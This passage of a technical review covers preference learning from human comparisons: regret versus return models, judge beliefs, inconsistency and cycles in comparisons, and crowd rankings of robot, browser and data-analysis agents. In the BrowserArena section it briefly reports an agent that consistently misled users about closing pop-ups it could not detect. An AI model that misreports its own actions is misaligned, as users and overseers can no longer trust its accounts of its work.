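| | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training (10) | Return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game (10) | Return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
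| New question (9) | Return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| New question, with chance (10) | Change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| | Regret | 65.9% | 61.2% |

Only the gains of more than six points are statistically significant. But the tests counted individual answers, and most groups had only nine or ten people, so one or two unusual participants could have affected the results.

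Showing participants the quantity had a large effect, but it requires the true reward, which a designer doesn't have in practice. Training also worked, except that learning about regret did not carry over to the new game. Participants trained on regret found it harder to concentrate and were less confident that they could work out the quantity. Rewording the question was the easiest intervention to apply and the least reliable. In the game with tunnels, the question aimed at change in expected return moved answers significantly towards the regret model instead, as measured using the models' probabilities.

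In all four experiments without chance, the groups that received no intervention gave answers that matched regret more often than return, by 7 to 15 points. This supports the 2022 finding with new participants and, in one case, a new game.

When people's choices agreed more closely with a model, that model usually learned better rewards from them. However, the return model learned worse rewards from people trained to follow return than from the untrained group, even though the trained group's choices matched return much more closely. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the model's inability to determine the zero point of the rewards.

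### Better measurement or a different preference

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that their methods change how people express a preference but not the underlying reward. This is plausible within the experiments because everyone had learned the same scoring rules and passed a test on them. The training therefore mainly affected how people used those rules to compare clips.

What people judge is harder to determine outside a game. A passer-by has no scoring rules for a delivery robot, and could honestly give different answers when asked which robot had better immediate outcomes and which made better decisions. The designer can measure these judgments better by asking one of the two questions and fitting the matching model, much as a survey improves when it asks about income before tax instead of just "income". But telling people that speed matters more than distance from pedestrians would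 change the values their answers reflect.

Participants' own opinions suggest that the line isn't always clear. They rated how often they agreed that the measure they were trained to use picked the better path, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 6.3 for people trained to use regret and 4.2 for people trained to use return, so the return group was giving many answers that it did not fully endorse. That need not matter if the designer knows that the answers refer only to what happened during the clip. In the car example, a judge following return should choose the car heading for the wall, and the reward model can still learn that crashes are bad from other clips that show one. If no clip shows a crash, the reward model can't learn about the danger from answers given under this instruction.

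The two kinds of answer can also complement each other. In a lottery, an example from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, answers about return would show that winning is better than losing, and answers about regret would show that buying the ticket was a mistake. To check more directly whether an instruction has distorted people's preferences, researchers could train one agent on each set of answers and ask the judges, with no instruction, which agent they would rather have. These experiments did not include that check.

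### Beliefs about what happens next

Regret and change in expected return both depend on what would happen after the clip ends, which a judge has to guess and can get wrong. The shorter the clip, the more the judge's answer may depend on that guess.

Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, object that people may not know the best policy and so can't measure an agent against it. In their model, a judge adds the clip's return to an estimate of the reward the agent will collect afterwards if it keeps behaving the same way. This is easier for the judge, who only has to extrapolate from the behaviour on screen. The estimate can still be wrong, though. It also depends on the agent, so a clip that ends in a promising position is worth less if the agent usually wastes such positions.

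A judge's mistaken beliefs can lead a reward model to learn the wrong goal. Suppose a judge thinks a dead-end alley is a short cut, and so prefers a clip in which the delivery robot turns into it. A reward model trained on the assumption that the judge knows the alley is a dead end will wrongly reward the robot for being in the alley. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) uses a similar example to argue against the regret model.

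They propose scoring a clip by its bootstrapped return, the sum of its rewards plus V(end), where V is now what the judge believes the last situation is worth. The program fits two functions to the answers, a reward r and a value V. The designer then discards V, which contains the judge's beliefs, and trains the agent on r. We can separate the two because a situation in the middle of a clip contributes only its reward, while the last one contributes the judge's expectations. If the judge likes clips that end in the alley but doesn't care whether the robot passes through it on the way to the same place, the alley has a high V but an ordinary r.

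Marklund and Van Roy prove that the fitted r expresses the judge's real goals under two main conditions. The goals must be expressible as a sum of rewards, and the judge must prefer one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it. The judge can be wrong about that future, but where a clip ends must not affect the imagined future forever.

In a simulation, two judges wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid, but one wrongly believed the robot could leave through one wall and reappear at the opposite side. Their answers differed, but the method recovered the same reward from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a lot for 25 squares. It learned faster when both clips in a comparison ended on the same square, because the judges' expectations then cancelled out.

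The next table, adapted from Marklund and Van Roy's analysis, shows which combinations recover the right goals given unlimited answers. The results assume the system itself has an accurate model of how the world works.

| What judges go by | Designer fits return | Designer fits regret | Designer fits bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regret | Only if beliefs are correct | Only if beliefs are correct | Only if beliefs are correct |
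| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

Bootstrapped return is never worse than the alternatives here, but it can't help when judges compare each decision with a mistaken idea of the best one, because their error affects every step, not only the last. Showing these judges where the alley leads before they answer would correct their belief, but someone would first have to know which beliefs are wrong.

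## How consistent people's comparisons are

Researchers use "inconsistency" for four different things. A judge may prefer a slow delivery robot to a fast one on Monday and reverse the answer on Thursday. One judge's answers may form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Two judges may disagree about the same pair. The majority's preferences may form a cycle even though every judge has a consistent ranking. Each kind of inconsistency needs its own measure, and each is a problem for different views of what the answers mean.

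| Inconsistency | Measure | What it damages |
|---|---|---|
| One judge changes an answer | Repeat agreement, the share of repeated pairs that get the same answer | Every view, because designers need more answers, and the voting view most of all if the judge had no real preference to report |
| One judge's answers form a cycle | Share of triples (sets of three recordings) that are cyclic | The shared-score and reliability views, if slips can't explain the cycles |
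| Two judges disagree | Kappa, which is agreement corrected for chance | The shared-score view, if judges contradict each other more than they contradict themselves |
| A majority forms a cycle | Cyclic share of the table of win rates | Any method that gives each recording a single score, even one that comes from a vote |

Training without a fixed score can handle either kind of cycle, but it has little advantage if majority cycles are rare. Rating each session on its own avoids cycles, but people can change their ratings as easily as their comparisons.

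### One judge, asked twice

Suppose a judge has a usual answer for each pair and gives it with probability p each time. Two of the judge's answers about the same pair then match with probability r = p² + (1 − p)². This repeat agreement is 79% if p is 88%, and 50% if the judge tosses a coin.

The best direct evidence on robot behaviour comes from *FARPLS* (Lyu, Das and colleagues, 2024), in which 42 people compared videos of a simulated robot arm moving a can from a table to a bin. The arm succeeded in every video, so the videos differed in things like speed, smoothness and whether the arm knocked other cans. Each person judged 105 different pairs and saw ten of them again at intervals during the session. Half of the participants used a plain interface with two videos side by side, and their repeat agreement was 0.79. The other half used an interface that marked moments such as collisions,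 charted unusual features and suggested a break when a repeated answer didn't match the first. Their repeat agreement was 0.89.

Chance reversals shrink the better recording's lead to 2p − 1 times its size, so detecting the same lead takes about 1/(2r − 1) times as many answers, which is 1.7 times as many when r is 0.79 and 1.3 times as many when r is 0.89. But the group with the extra help took 39% longer, which cancels the saving. The two groups' confidence in their answers did not differ significantly, so judges may not notice how often they reverse themselves.

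Before building the system, Lyu and colleagues interviewed 12 other people who had compared similar videos. The interviewees' comments suggest several reasons why people reverse their answers. One person began by treating a knocked-over can as a serious fault, then saw that the robot could still pick it up and changed priorities. Another missed a small collision between the can and the table. A third called the work "incredibly tedious". Someone whose priorities change isn't being careless, and their later answers may be better than their earlier ones.

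All the repeats came within one session, when people might still remember their first answer. A longer gap probably lowers agreement, but the evidence for this comes from comparisons of text. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people chose between chatbot answers to questions they had asked in the past, then repeated the comparisons three days later. They chose the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68%). Agreement was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better, but with so few comparisons this difference could be due to chance.

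Repeating some questions adds little to the work of collecting comparisons. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) asks people to choose among possible robot actions in 1,800 scenarios and repeats only 20 of those scenarios. It uses the repeats to give unstable answers less weight while keeping lasting differences between people.

However, a judge can have high repeat agreement while applying a different criterion from the one the designer intended. For example, one who always takes "better" to mean "faster" will answer consistently even if the designer meant "safer".

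### Whether a few bad judges cause the instability

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that instability is a normal feature of how people answer. If they are right, a designer could not prevent most reversals by removing a few people or discounting their answers. Their evidence comes from people rating text on a 100-point scale rather than making comparisons. In one dataset, people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were, and the typical person gave ratings at least 15 points apart to 37% of the pairs of similar requests. In the other, where people rated chatbots' answers, the typical figure was 56%. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

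These percentages overstate the problem, because similar requests can differ in how harmful they are. A better test uses three pairs of requests that the researchers thought differed only in wording. Judges' marks for the two requests in a pair differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. For two ways of asking how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, the average mark also differed by 15 points. This difference in averages suggests that the wording shifted people's marks in the same direction, and asking more people wouldn't remove that error.

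Some judges were more consistent than others, but the differences were gradual rather than a split between reliable and unreliable groups. Personal characteristics such as age or ideology explained little of this variation. Inconsistencies persisted even among people who passed attention checks.

This weakens the case for reliability weights, which help most when a minority of judges is much worse than the rest. Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern in comparisons of chatbot responses. Most of their reliability estimates fell between 0.5 and 0.8, and the few below 0.4 were mainly for people who had judged too few pairs for a stable estimate.

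Removing unstable judges can also change the group's standard. In the data on harmful requests, the steadier half of the judges gave marks 13 points higher on average, and excluding the least steady judges reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the instability is biased towards leniency. But their measure compares how much a judge's marks vary within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across random sets of requests. A judge who carefully separates mild from serious privacy violations would therefore also look unstable.

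People may reverse some of their choices because both options are acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 people in Malaysia marked chatbot responses as acceptable or not, with three people and three responses per prompt. For 79% of the prompts, a majority approved at least two responses. *Hidden Consensus* interprets this as support for several valid viewpoints, but people approved 65% of all responses, and random approval at that rate would produce about the same result (81%). The study does show that people often accept more than one option. If a judge forced to choose between two acceptable recordings picks differently each time, little is lost, as long as the reward model learns that they are about equally good.

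### Cycles in one judge's answers

A judge who tosses a coin for every pair produces a cycle in a quarter of all triples, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are cyclic. If a judge has a true ranking and gives the right answer to each pair with probability p, the share of cyclic triples is p(1 − p), half the rate at which the judge reverses repeated answers. People using the plain interface reversed 21% of their repeated answers, so slips alone would make about 10% of their triples cyclic. The share would be lower if most slips happened on close pairs, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. A much higher share would suggest that the judge's preferences are cyclic.

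A judge's comparisons can form a cycle if the judge ignores small differences. Suppose three delivery robots pass a pedestrian at distances of 100, 85 and 70 centimetres, and the ones that pass closer are faster. A judge who doesn't care about differences in distance under 20 centimetres will prefer the second robot to the first and the third to the second, because each is faster. But the third passes 30 centimetres closer than the first, so the judge prefers the first to the third.

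Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the classic demonstration of cycles in individuals, used gambles with the same structure. People tended to choose the larger prize when two gambles had nearly equal chances of winning, and the safer gamble when the chances differed more. Tversky selected 8 of 18 people for the main experiment because they showed signs of this pattern, so the study shows that such cycles can happen but not how common they are. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) cites several later studies that report cycles and others that dispute how often they occur.

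*Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) describes preferences as frequently intransitive, but the example it gives isn't a cycle. A user prefers fast robots to slow ones and silent robots to talkative ones, but dislikes a robot that is both fast and silent because it might startle people. This user could rank the fast talkative robot first, then the slow silent one, the slow talkative one and the fast silent one. A reward that adds separate points for speed and silence couldn't reproduce this ranking, but a more flexible reward model could.

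### Disagreement between judges

The usual measure of agreement between two judges is kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often the judges would agree if each kept the same overall mix of answers but gave them at random.

Kappa can mislead when nearly all answers are the same. For *PairPref* (2026), a set of test questions for chatbots, two people checked whether 200 pairs of questions were properly matched. One accepted all of them and the other accepted 199. They agreed 99.5% of the time, but chance agreement was also 99.5%, so kappa was 0. On another check, where both answers were common, they agreed 99.25% of the time and kappa was 0.985. Comparisons mostly avoid this problem if the program randomises which recording appears on the left. Chance agreement is then about 50%, so kappa is twice the observed agreement,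 minus one.

A low kappa refutes the shared-score view only if it is lower than the judges' own reversals would explain. If everyone shared one score and erred as often as the people with the plain interface, two judges would agree 79% of the time and kappa would be 0.58. Li and colleagues found a much lower kappa, 0.15, for plans to repair a computer, but their judges read text and did not repeat any comparisons, so we don't know how much of the gap is noise.

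*A Graph Neural Network to Model Disruption in Human-Aware Robot Navigation* (2021) reports how well four judges of robot behaviour agreed with themselves and with each other, although they scored scenes one at a time instead of comparing them. Each judge scored 200 scenes twice, and each pair of judges had at least 609 scenes in common. On one question, judges' agreement with themselves was "almost perfect", which normally means a kappa above 0.8. Their agreement with each other was mostly "substantial" (0.6 to 0.8), and lower for one pair. Agreement was generally lower on a second question, which the researchers attribute to different opinions about how a robot should move to reach its goal efficiently. The results suggest that people disagree about robots partly because of lasting differences of opinion, not just random slips, but four people are too few to show how large those differences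 usually are.

### Cycles in the majority

Kenneth May's *Intransitivity, Utility, and the Aggregation of Preference Patterns* (1954) is the classic demonstration of a majority cycle. May asked 62 students to choose between imaginary marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth. The students preferred A to B by 39 to 23, B to C by 57 to 5, and C to A by 33 to 29.

However, 17 of the students had the same cycle in their own answers. Without them, B beats A by 23 to 22, A beats C by 29 to 16 and B beats C by 40 to 5, so the majority ranks B first, A second and C third. A majority cycle therefore doesn't prove that people with consistent rankings want different things.

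#### Measuring the cyclic share

Counting cycles doesn't measure how strong they are. A more informative method splits the log-odds of each win rate into a part from scores and a cyclic part, as in the section on training without a fixed score. In this example, 62% of judges prefer F to M, 70% prefer M to S and 45% prefer S to F.

| Pair | Judges who prefer the first | Log-odds | Part from scores | Cyclic part |
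|---|---|---|---|---|
| F over M | 62% | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| M over S | 70% | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| S over F | 45% | −0.20 | −0.58 | 0.38 |

The log-odds add up to 1.14 around the loop, so the cyclic part of each comparison is a third of that, or 0.38. The cyclic share is the sum of the squared cyclic parts (3 × 0.38², or 0.43) divided by the sum of the squared log-odds (1.00), which is 43%.

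The majorities still rank the recordings F, M, S. If 10 of every 100 judges switched from F to S, 55% would prefer S to F, the cyclic share would rise to 79%, and the majorities would form a cycle. With three recordings, the majorities always form a ranking when the cyclic share is below one third and always form a cycle when it is above two thirds. In between, the result depends on how the win rates are spread.

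The stronger assumptions fail at much smaller cyclic shares. In an example from Singh and Davidov with evenly spaced scores, strong transitivity requires the gap between neighbouring scores to be more than twice the cyclic part, which corresponds to a cyclic share below one ninth. The ranking itself holds until the gap falls to half the cyclic part, at a share of two thirds. Bradley–Terry allows no cyclic part.

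In larger tables, the cyclic share can be high purely by chance when only five people judge each pair. Thirty recordings make 435 pairs, and the scores account for only 29 of the 435 independent numbers in the table. The other 406 are cyclic. Random variation spreads over all 435, so about 93% of it looks cyclic. A designer should compare the observed cyclic share with the shares in tables simulated from the fitted scores with the same number of judges.

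#### Whether majority cycles are almost certain

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that majority cycles become almost certain as the number of options grows. With at least three judges and n chatbot responses, the chance of at least one cycle is at least

1 − c₁ exp(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. Dong and colleagues describe this as a result about a growing pool of judges, but the theorem fixes the number of judges and adds responses. More responses make more triples, and a single cyclic triple is enough.

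The theorem assumes that every judge has a strict ranking and that all rankings are equally likely, so the judges have no tastes in common. This assumption is known as impartial culture. A second version uses the Luce model, which gives each response a weight. A judge picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then picks a second the same way from the remaining responses, and so on. The weights must stay between fixed limits however many responses there are.

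Judges with shared standards tend to rank options similarly, which makes cycles less likely. The table shows the chance of a majority cycle among three options under both assumptions.

| How judges form their rankings | 3 judges | Very many judges |
|---|---|---|
| All rankings equally likely | 5.6% | 8.8% |
| Luce model with weights 4, 2 and 1 | 2.5% | 0% |

Adding judges makes a cycle slightly more likely when the judges' preferences have nothing in common, and eliminates it when the responses have different weights. In the Luce model, the chance that a judge prefers one response to another is the first response's weight divided by the sum of the two weights, so win rates in the whole population fit Bradley–Terry exactly. The cycles in the second version of the theorem therefore come from asking a limited panel about ever more responses, many of them almost equally good, and don't show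 that the whole population's preferences can't be represented by scores.

One cycle also doesn't make a ranking useless. If everybody in a large crowd ranked 30 recordings at random, about 9% of the 4,060 triples would be cyclic. At least one cycle would be practically certain, but the other 91% of triples would have a consistent order. Liu, Long and colleagues also give an example with four responses in which three form a cycle but the fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53% of the votes, so a designer who needs only the best response could ignore the cycle. However, they prove that under the same assumptions, such an overall winner also becomes unlikely as responses are added.

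### How much inconsistency a ranking can tolerate

A ranking can still be accurate when judges often reverse their answers at random, as long as they do better than chance. At the 68% repeat agreement of the three-day study, a designer would need about 2.8 times as many answers as from perfectly steady judges. That is expensive but feasible, especially when a reward model pools answers about similar recordings. A ranking can also remain useful when the comparisons have a moderate cyclic part, but the gaps between its scores become less reliable, which matters because an agent trained on the scores depends on those gaps. Collecting more answers can't correct a bias that most judges share.

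For trajectories, Lyu and colleagues measured reversals but not cycles, although their data should contain enough answers to estimate cycles too. Each person using the plain interface compared about a quarter of the possible pairs among 30 videos, so each should have answered all three pairs in about 56 triples of videos. About five people judged each pair, so the data would also give a rough estimate of majority cycles.

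Those videos showed one simple task and lasted at most a few seconds. None of the studies here asked people to repeat comparisons of long agent sessions, where judges have more to overlook and forget. A useful study would have people compare such sessions, then judge some of the same pairs again several days later. It would also give different judges enough of the same pairs to distinguish people changing their own answers from lasting disagreement between people.

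## What crowd rankings of agents have shown

Since 2021, researchers have asked crowds to compare recordings of agents playing Minecraft, moving objects with robot arms, browsing the web and analysing data, and have used the votes to rank the agents. A ranking is stable if more votes, other judges or other tasks would barely change it. A stable ranking can still be wrong, so it helps to also measure performance without relying on the votes.

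### Updating after each vote or fitting all votes together

The earliest of these projects used TrueSkill, which Herbrich and colleagues at Microsoft published in 2006 for matching players in online games. TrueSkill represents each agent's skill as a bell curve. The mean is the best current guess at the agent's skill, and the standard deviation is the uncertainty in that guess. A new agent normally starts with a mean of 25 and an uncertainty of 8.3.

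After each vote, the winner's mean rises and the loser's falls, and both uncertainties shrink. If two new agents meet, the winner moves to 29.2 and the loser to 20.8, and both uncertainties drop to 7.2. An agent with a long record moves much less. If a newcomer beats an agent that also has a mean of 25 but an uncertainty of only 1, the newcomer gains 5.4 points and the established agent loses less than 0.1. (These figures use the standard settings and ignore ties.)

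The predicted chance of winning depends on both numbers:

P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(2β² + σ_A² + σ_B²)).

Here μ is an agent's mean, σ is its uncertainty, and β, normally 4.2, allows for variation in the agent's performance between attempts. Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. With means of 29.2 and 20.8, the favourite has a 76% chance of winning if both uncertainties are 7.2 and a 92% chance if both are 1.

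A Bradley–Terry fit instead finds the scores that best explain all the votes at once, so its scores, unlike TrueSkill's, don't depend on the order of the votes. If A beats B and then B beats A, Bradley–Terry gives them equal scores, but TrueSkill puts B ahead by 26.5 to 23.5, because the second result was less expected and so moved the ratings further. An exact calculation would also give a tie, but TrueSkill approximates it by keeping only two numbers per agent and discarding how the agents' ratings depend on each other.

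Updating ratings after every vote makes sense for players who improve over time, but a recording doesn't change. *CoArena* (Kovuru and Jannu, 2026) describes a ranking of computer-using agents that updates after each vote to show judges the effect of their choice, but bases its published leaderboard on a Bradley–Terry model refitted to all the votes at regular intervals. Refitting also lets the operators remove votes later found to be invalid.

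TrueSkill has the advantage of producing an uncertainty with each rating, which helps in deciding which agents to compare next and when to stop. Researchers who use Bradley–Terry usually estimate uncertainties by bootstrapping. They draw a random sample of the votes, with repeats allowed, refit the model, and do this hundreds of times to see how much the ratings vary.

### The Minecraft contests

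The organisers of the MineRL BASALT contest chose four tasks in Minecraft because nobody could easily write a reward for them: finding a cave, making a scenic waterfall, penning animals without disrupting a village, and building a village house. According to the *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), ten teams entered agents for all four. Paid contractors watched two agents attempt the same task from the same starting world and said which had done it better.

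The organisers calculated separate TrueSkill ratings for each task and collected votes until the order looked reasonably stable, which took thousands of comparisons. To combine the ratings, they took how far each agent was above or below the average on a task, divided it by the spread of ratings on that task, and averaged the results across tasks. They never divided by less than 1. Without that floor, tiny differences on the house-building task, where every agent got a similar score, could have counted as much as large differences on other tasks.

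After thousands of votes, three teams finished well ahead of the rest but too close to each other to rank reliably. The organisers thought a second round of voting might have put those three in a different order. Each of the three did well on a different task, so their order also depended on how the organisers averaged the tasks.

*BEDD* (2023) describes a public dataset from the 2022 contest. It contains 3,049 comparisons by 65 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The comparisons took 273 hours in total, or more than five minutes each. The 17 players were the agents of the top 13 teams, a simple imitation-learning agent, an agent that acted at random, and two human experts. These players form 136 pairs, with an average of about 22 comparisons per pair, spread over several tasks.

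Judges also wrote their reasons and answered specific questions, such as which player was more human-like and which had achieved particular things. Researchers can use these answers to check whether an overall preference matches what happened in the video. The human experts and the random agent provide another rough check, since a ranking that didn't put them near opposite ends would be hard to trust. They also give later researchers fixed points of comparison, which are useful because ratings from votes are meaningful only within the group of agents compared. The 2021 organisers warned against comparing scores across years for this reason.

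### Robot policies

RoboArena's evaluators, at seven universities, had to set up the scene the same way for both policies in a comparison, but could choose a new scene and task for the next comparison. This gave Atreya and colleagues far more variety than a fixed test would have, and no single laboratory could easily bias the results.

They also checked the ranking more thoroughly than the other projects here did. After each of the 612 comparisons, the evaluator ran the other five policies on the same task. All seven received a progress score from 0 to 100, where 100 meant that the robot had completed the task. They then ranked the policies by average score over the 4,284 runs and tested the rankings from votes against this order.

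The ranking from the votes came close to this order after only about 100 comparisons and got closer with more. A version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows for different kinds of task gave the most accurate results, ahead of ordinary Bradley–Terry and Elo ratings. It treats a win as one policy succeeding where the other fails, sorts the comparisons into hidden groups of tasks, and estimates from the votes alone how hard each group is and which policies are unusually good at it.

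A conventional evaluation, with 17 fixed tasks and 44 attempts per policy, matched the reference order less well than the votes did. Part of this difference comes from the test's design, because the reference order is based on the same scenes and tasks as the votes, while the conventional evaluation used its own. The voters also gave the progress scores, so a preference for a certain style of movement could have affected both the votes and the scores. The result is still good evidence that pairwise votes can recover an order based on average performance.

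Evaluators regularly gave two policies equal progress scores but clearly preferred one, for example because it moved more quickly or confidently. Atreya and colleagues recommend reporting both progress scores and votes.

*RobotArena ∞* (Jangir, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) moved the comparisons into simulation. Its software turns a video of a real robot into a simulated copy of the scene, in which any number of policies can attempt the same task from the same starting point. Crowd workers watched pairs of videos without knowing which policies they showed, chose the better one or declared a tie, and explained their choice in writing. The researchers collected 8,749 comparisons of six policies, or more than 580 per pair, and fitted the Bradley–Terry model to those that weren't ties.

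The resulting order exactly matched one based on progress scores from an AI model, which was given the video frames and the simulator's record of object positions. Two unrelated orders of six policies would match exactly only one time in 720. But the AI's scores are an imperfect standard. In another set of scenes, one policy scored well by slowly lowering its arm onto the table, where the target object happened to be.

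Agreement within one set of scenes also doesn't guarantee the same order in another. X-VLA was one of the two best policies in the scenes the crowd judged, which were copied from a dataset that robot developers often use for training. In scenes copied from a less familiar dataset, X-VLA's AI score was zero, and RoboVLM, which had done worse than X-VLA in the first set, came first.

Jangir and colleagues also tested three of the policies on a real-world version of one task, putting a carrot on a plate. Two succeeded in both simulation and reality, and one failed in both. This is encouraging, but one task isn't enough to show whether the ranking of all six policies would be the same with real robots.

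### Agents that use browsers and computers

Arena now ranks agents without pairwise votes, but two other projects have used such votes and had several people judge the same recordings.

In *BrowserArena*, Anupam, Brown and colleagues (2025) asked people recruited online to think of a task that required using websites. Two agents, each running a different language model, attempted the task. The person then saw the agents' answers, a written account of their steps and an animation of the browser, and voted for one agent or a tie. After removing invalid responses and technical failures, the researchers had 109 votes on five models. Each model appeared in about 44 comparisons on average, so chance could move a win rate of 50% by about 15 percentage points either way.

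A Bradley–Terry model fit to users' votes ranked DeepSeek-R1 first, although it was the only model that couldn't see images. In a separate test, it consistently misled users about closing pop-up banners that it couldn't detect. The votes may still reflect what users valued in their own tasks, but ranking first doesn't show that an agent describes its work accurately.

To measure agreement, Anupam and colleagues collected 165 new judgements on 25 of the original tasks.

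| | Ties included | Ties removed |
|---|---|---|
| New judges agree with each other | 57.6% | 83% |
| Majority of new judges agrees with the original vote | 63.2% | 100% |

The researchers conclude that people mostly ranked the agents the same way but disagreed on how large a difference had to be before they named a winner. This is plausible, but removing ties also removes the closest contests, where people would be most likely to disagree. The sample is also very small. A result of 63.2% fits 12 tasks out of 19 but no whole number of tasks out of 25, so some tasks may have been left out of the calculation.

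The study also reports a sizable gap between people and AI judges, but the evidence for it is weak. With ties included, GPT-4o agreed with the original votes 68% of the time, slightly more than the majority of the new human judges did.

In the larger *Computer Agent Arena*, users chose a Windows or Ubuntu desktop, set it up with files or websites, and gave the same task to two unnamed agents on identical virtual computers. They then watched replays, chose the better agent or a tie, and marked whether each agent had completed the task correctly. The researchers collected 3,418 votes and kept 2,201, which came from 1,058 people. They ranked 12 agents by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the kept votes.

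Three people independently judged a sample of 100 recordings. Their agreement on preferences, corrected for chance, was 0.72, compared with the 0.15 that Li and colleagues found for repair plans. The recordings may have been easier to judge than the plans because one agent often succeeded where the other plainly failed. The agents' success rates, as judged by users, ranged from 9% to 52%.

The researchers also randomly altered some of the votes and used Kendall's tau to measure how much the ranking changed. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs of agents that stay in the same order minus the share that switch.

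| Votes altered | Kendall's tau | Pairs of agents that switch, out of 66 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.87 | about 4 |
| 20% | 0.76 | about 8 |
| 30% | 0.61 | about 13 |

A good deal of careless voting leaves the broad order intact, but neighbouring agents easily trade places. Claude Sonnet 4, in first place, led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 27 points, which corresponds to winning 54% of comparisons between them. The paper reports that their confidence intervals don't overlap, which is surprising because with 416 and 507 votes, chance should move each rating by about 25 points or more either way. Users also judged the two almost equally successful, at 52.0% and 52.3%, so it is safer to treat them as tied.

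The ranking also depended on the tasks. Operator and UI-TARS-1.5 both rank above Claude 3.7 Sonnet on two published web benchmarks, but they ranked below it here. Of the 1,000 user tasks the researchers sorted, only 207 resembled those in OSWorld, a standard test of computer use, and UI-TARS-1.5 did better on that group. A crowd ranking and a fixed benchmark can therefore disagree without either being wrong, because they may measure performance on different work.

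How a project counts ties may matter as much as how it collects votes. *Computer Agent Arena* counts a tie as half a win for each side, and a third of its votes were ties. Jangir and colleagues leave ties out, and Anupam and colleagues accept ties but ignore votes calling both agents bad. If people disagree most about when to call a tie, as the BrowserArena results suggest, these choices could affect the gaps between ratings and perhaps the order of closely rated agents.

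### What wins a vote

In *Computer Agent Arena*, the agents that users most often marked as correct also tended to win the most votes. This is reassuring but not independent evidence, because the same person gave both answers in the same sitting. When both agents were correct, users did not consistently prefer the one that took fewer steps or less time. They seemed to prefer agents that asked one or two clarifying questions, which had higher win rates than agents that asked none or many.

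*DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied in more detail what predicts votes. Users supplied a dataset and a question, and two agents each produced a complete analysis, usually with a written report. Users chose one model, and the platform chose its opponent and hid the names until the vote. The study covers 2,038 votes by 779 people on 12 models.

At the top of the Bradley–Terry ratings, Claude Opus 5 clearly led GPT-5.6 Sol, by 133 points (95% confidence interval 73 to 196). The models in fifth to eighth place were within 43 points of each other, and their confidence intervals overlapped.

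The top-ranked agent also depends on what voters care about. Users could give reasons for their votes, and 61% of those who did said the winner was more complete, while 49% said it was more accurate. Claude Opus 5 came first among votes that mentioned completeness, and GPT-5.6 Sol among those that mentioned accuracy.

Sun and colleagues then measured nine features of each analysis and estimated how strongly each predicted the vote, controlling for the other eight and for which models were competing. The table shows the four features with a clear effect. The last column gives an analysis's chance of winning an otherwise even contest when it leads on that feature by a typical amount (one standard deviation).

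| Feature | Change in the odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| More figures | × 1.68 | 63% |
| Longer running time | × 1.59 | 61% |
| More tables | × 1.58 | 61% |
| More files produced | × 1.24 | 55% |

The number of words, pages and tool calls had no clear effect once the other features were in the model, so users evidently didn't reward length for its own sake. But we can't conclude that adding charts wins votes, since a more thorough analysis would take longer and contain more charts. A direct test would show people the same analysis with and without the extra charts. The result for running time applies only to comparisons that ended in a vote, and some users stopped a slow agent before it finished.

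The researchers had three AI models judge 500 of the same pairs. Each agreed with the human vote about two thirds of the time. The AI judges' rankings correlated with the human ranking at 0.46 to 0.64, where 1 would be an identical order. Some of the difference must be noise, because each ranked model appeared in only about 83 of these comparisons on average.

Sun and colleagues report that people chose the report with more figures in 70% of these 500 pairs, while the AI judges chose it in 57%. Across all 2,038 votes, however, people chose it only 57% of the time. The 500 pairs therefore seem unusual in this respect, and the preference for figures may not distinguish people from AI judges in general.

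More worryingly, people chose the more correct report in only 15 of the 37 pairs in which the AI judges agreed that one report was more correct and the other had better figures. With so few pairs, this is compatible with people choosing at random, and the AI judges may have been wrong about which report was more correct. Experts who didn't vote could check the analyses to settle that.

### Which rankings have an independent check

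| Ranking | Agents | Votes | Rating method | Other evidence about the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BASALT 2021 | 10 teams | Thousands | TrueSkill | None, since the tasks had no automatic measure of success |
| RoboArena | 7 | 612 | Bradley–Terry with task effects | Progress scores for every policy on every task, from the same evaluators |
| RobotArena ∞ | 6 | 8,749 | Bradley–Terry | Progress scores from an AI model, and one real task |
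| BrowserArena | 5 | 109 | Bradley–Terry | New votes on 25 tasks |
| Computer Agent Arena | 12 | 2,201 | Bradley–Terry | Voters' own judgements of correctness, and benchmarks with different tasks |
| DSArena | 12 | 2,038 | Bradley–Terry | AI judges, who disagreed with a third of the votes |

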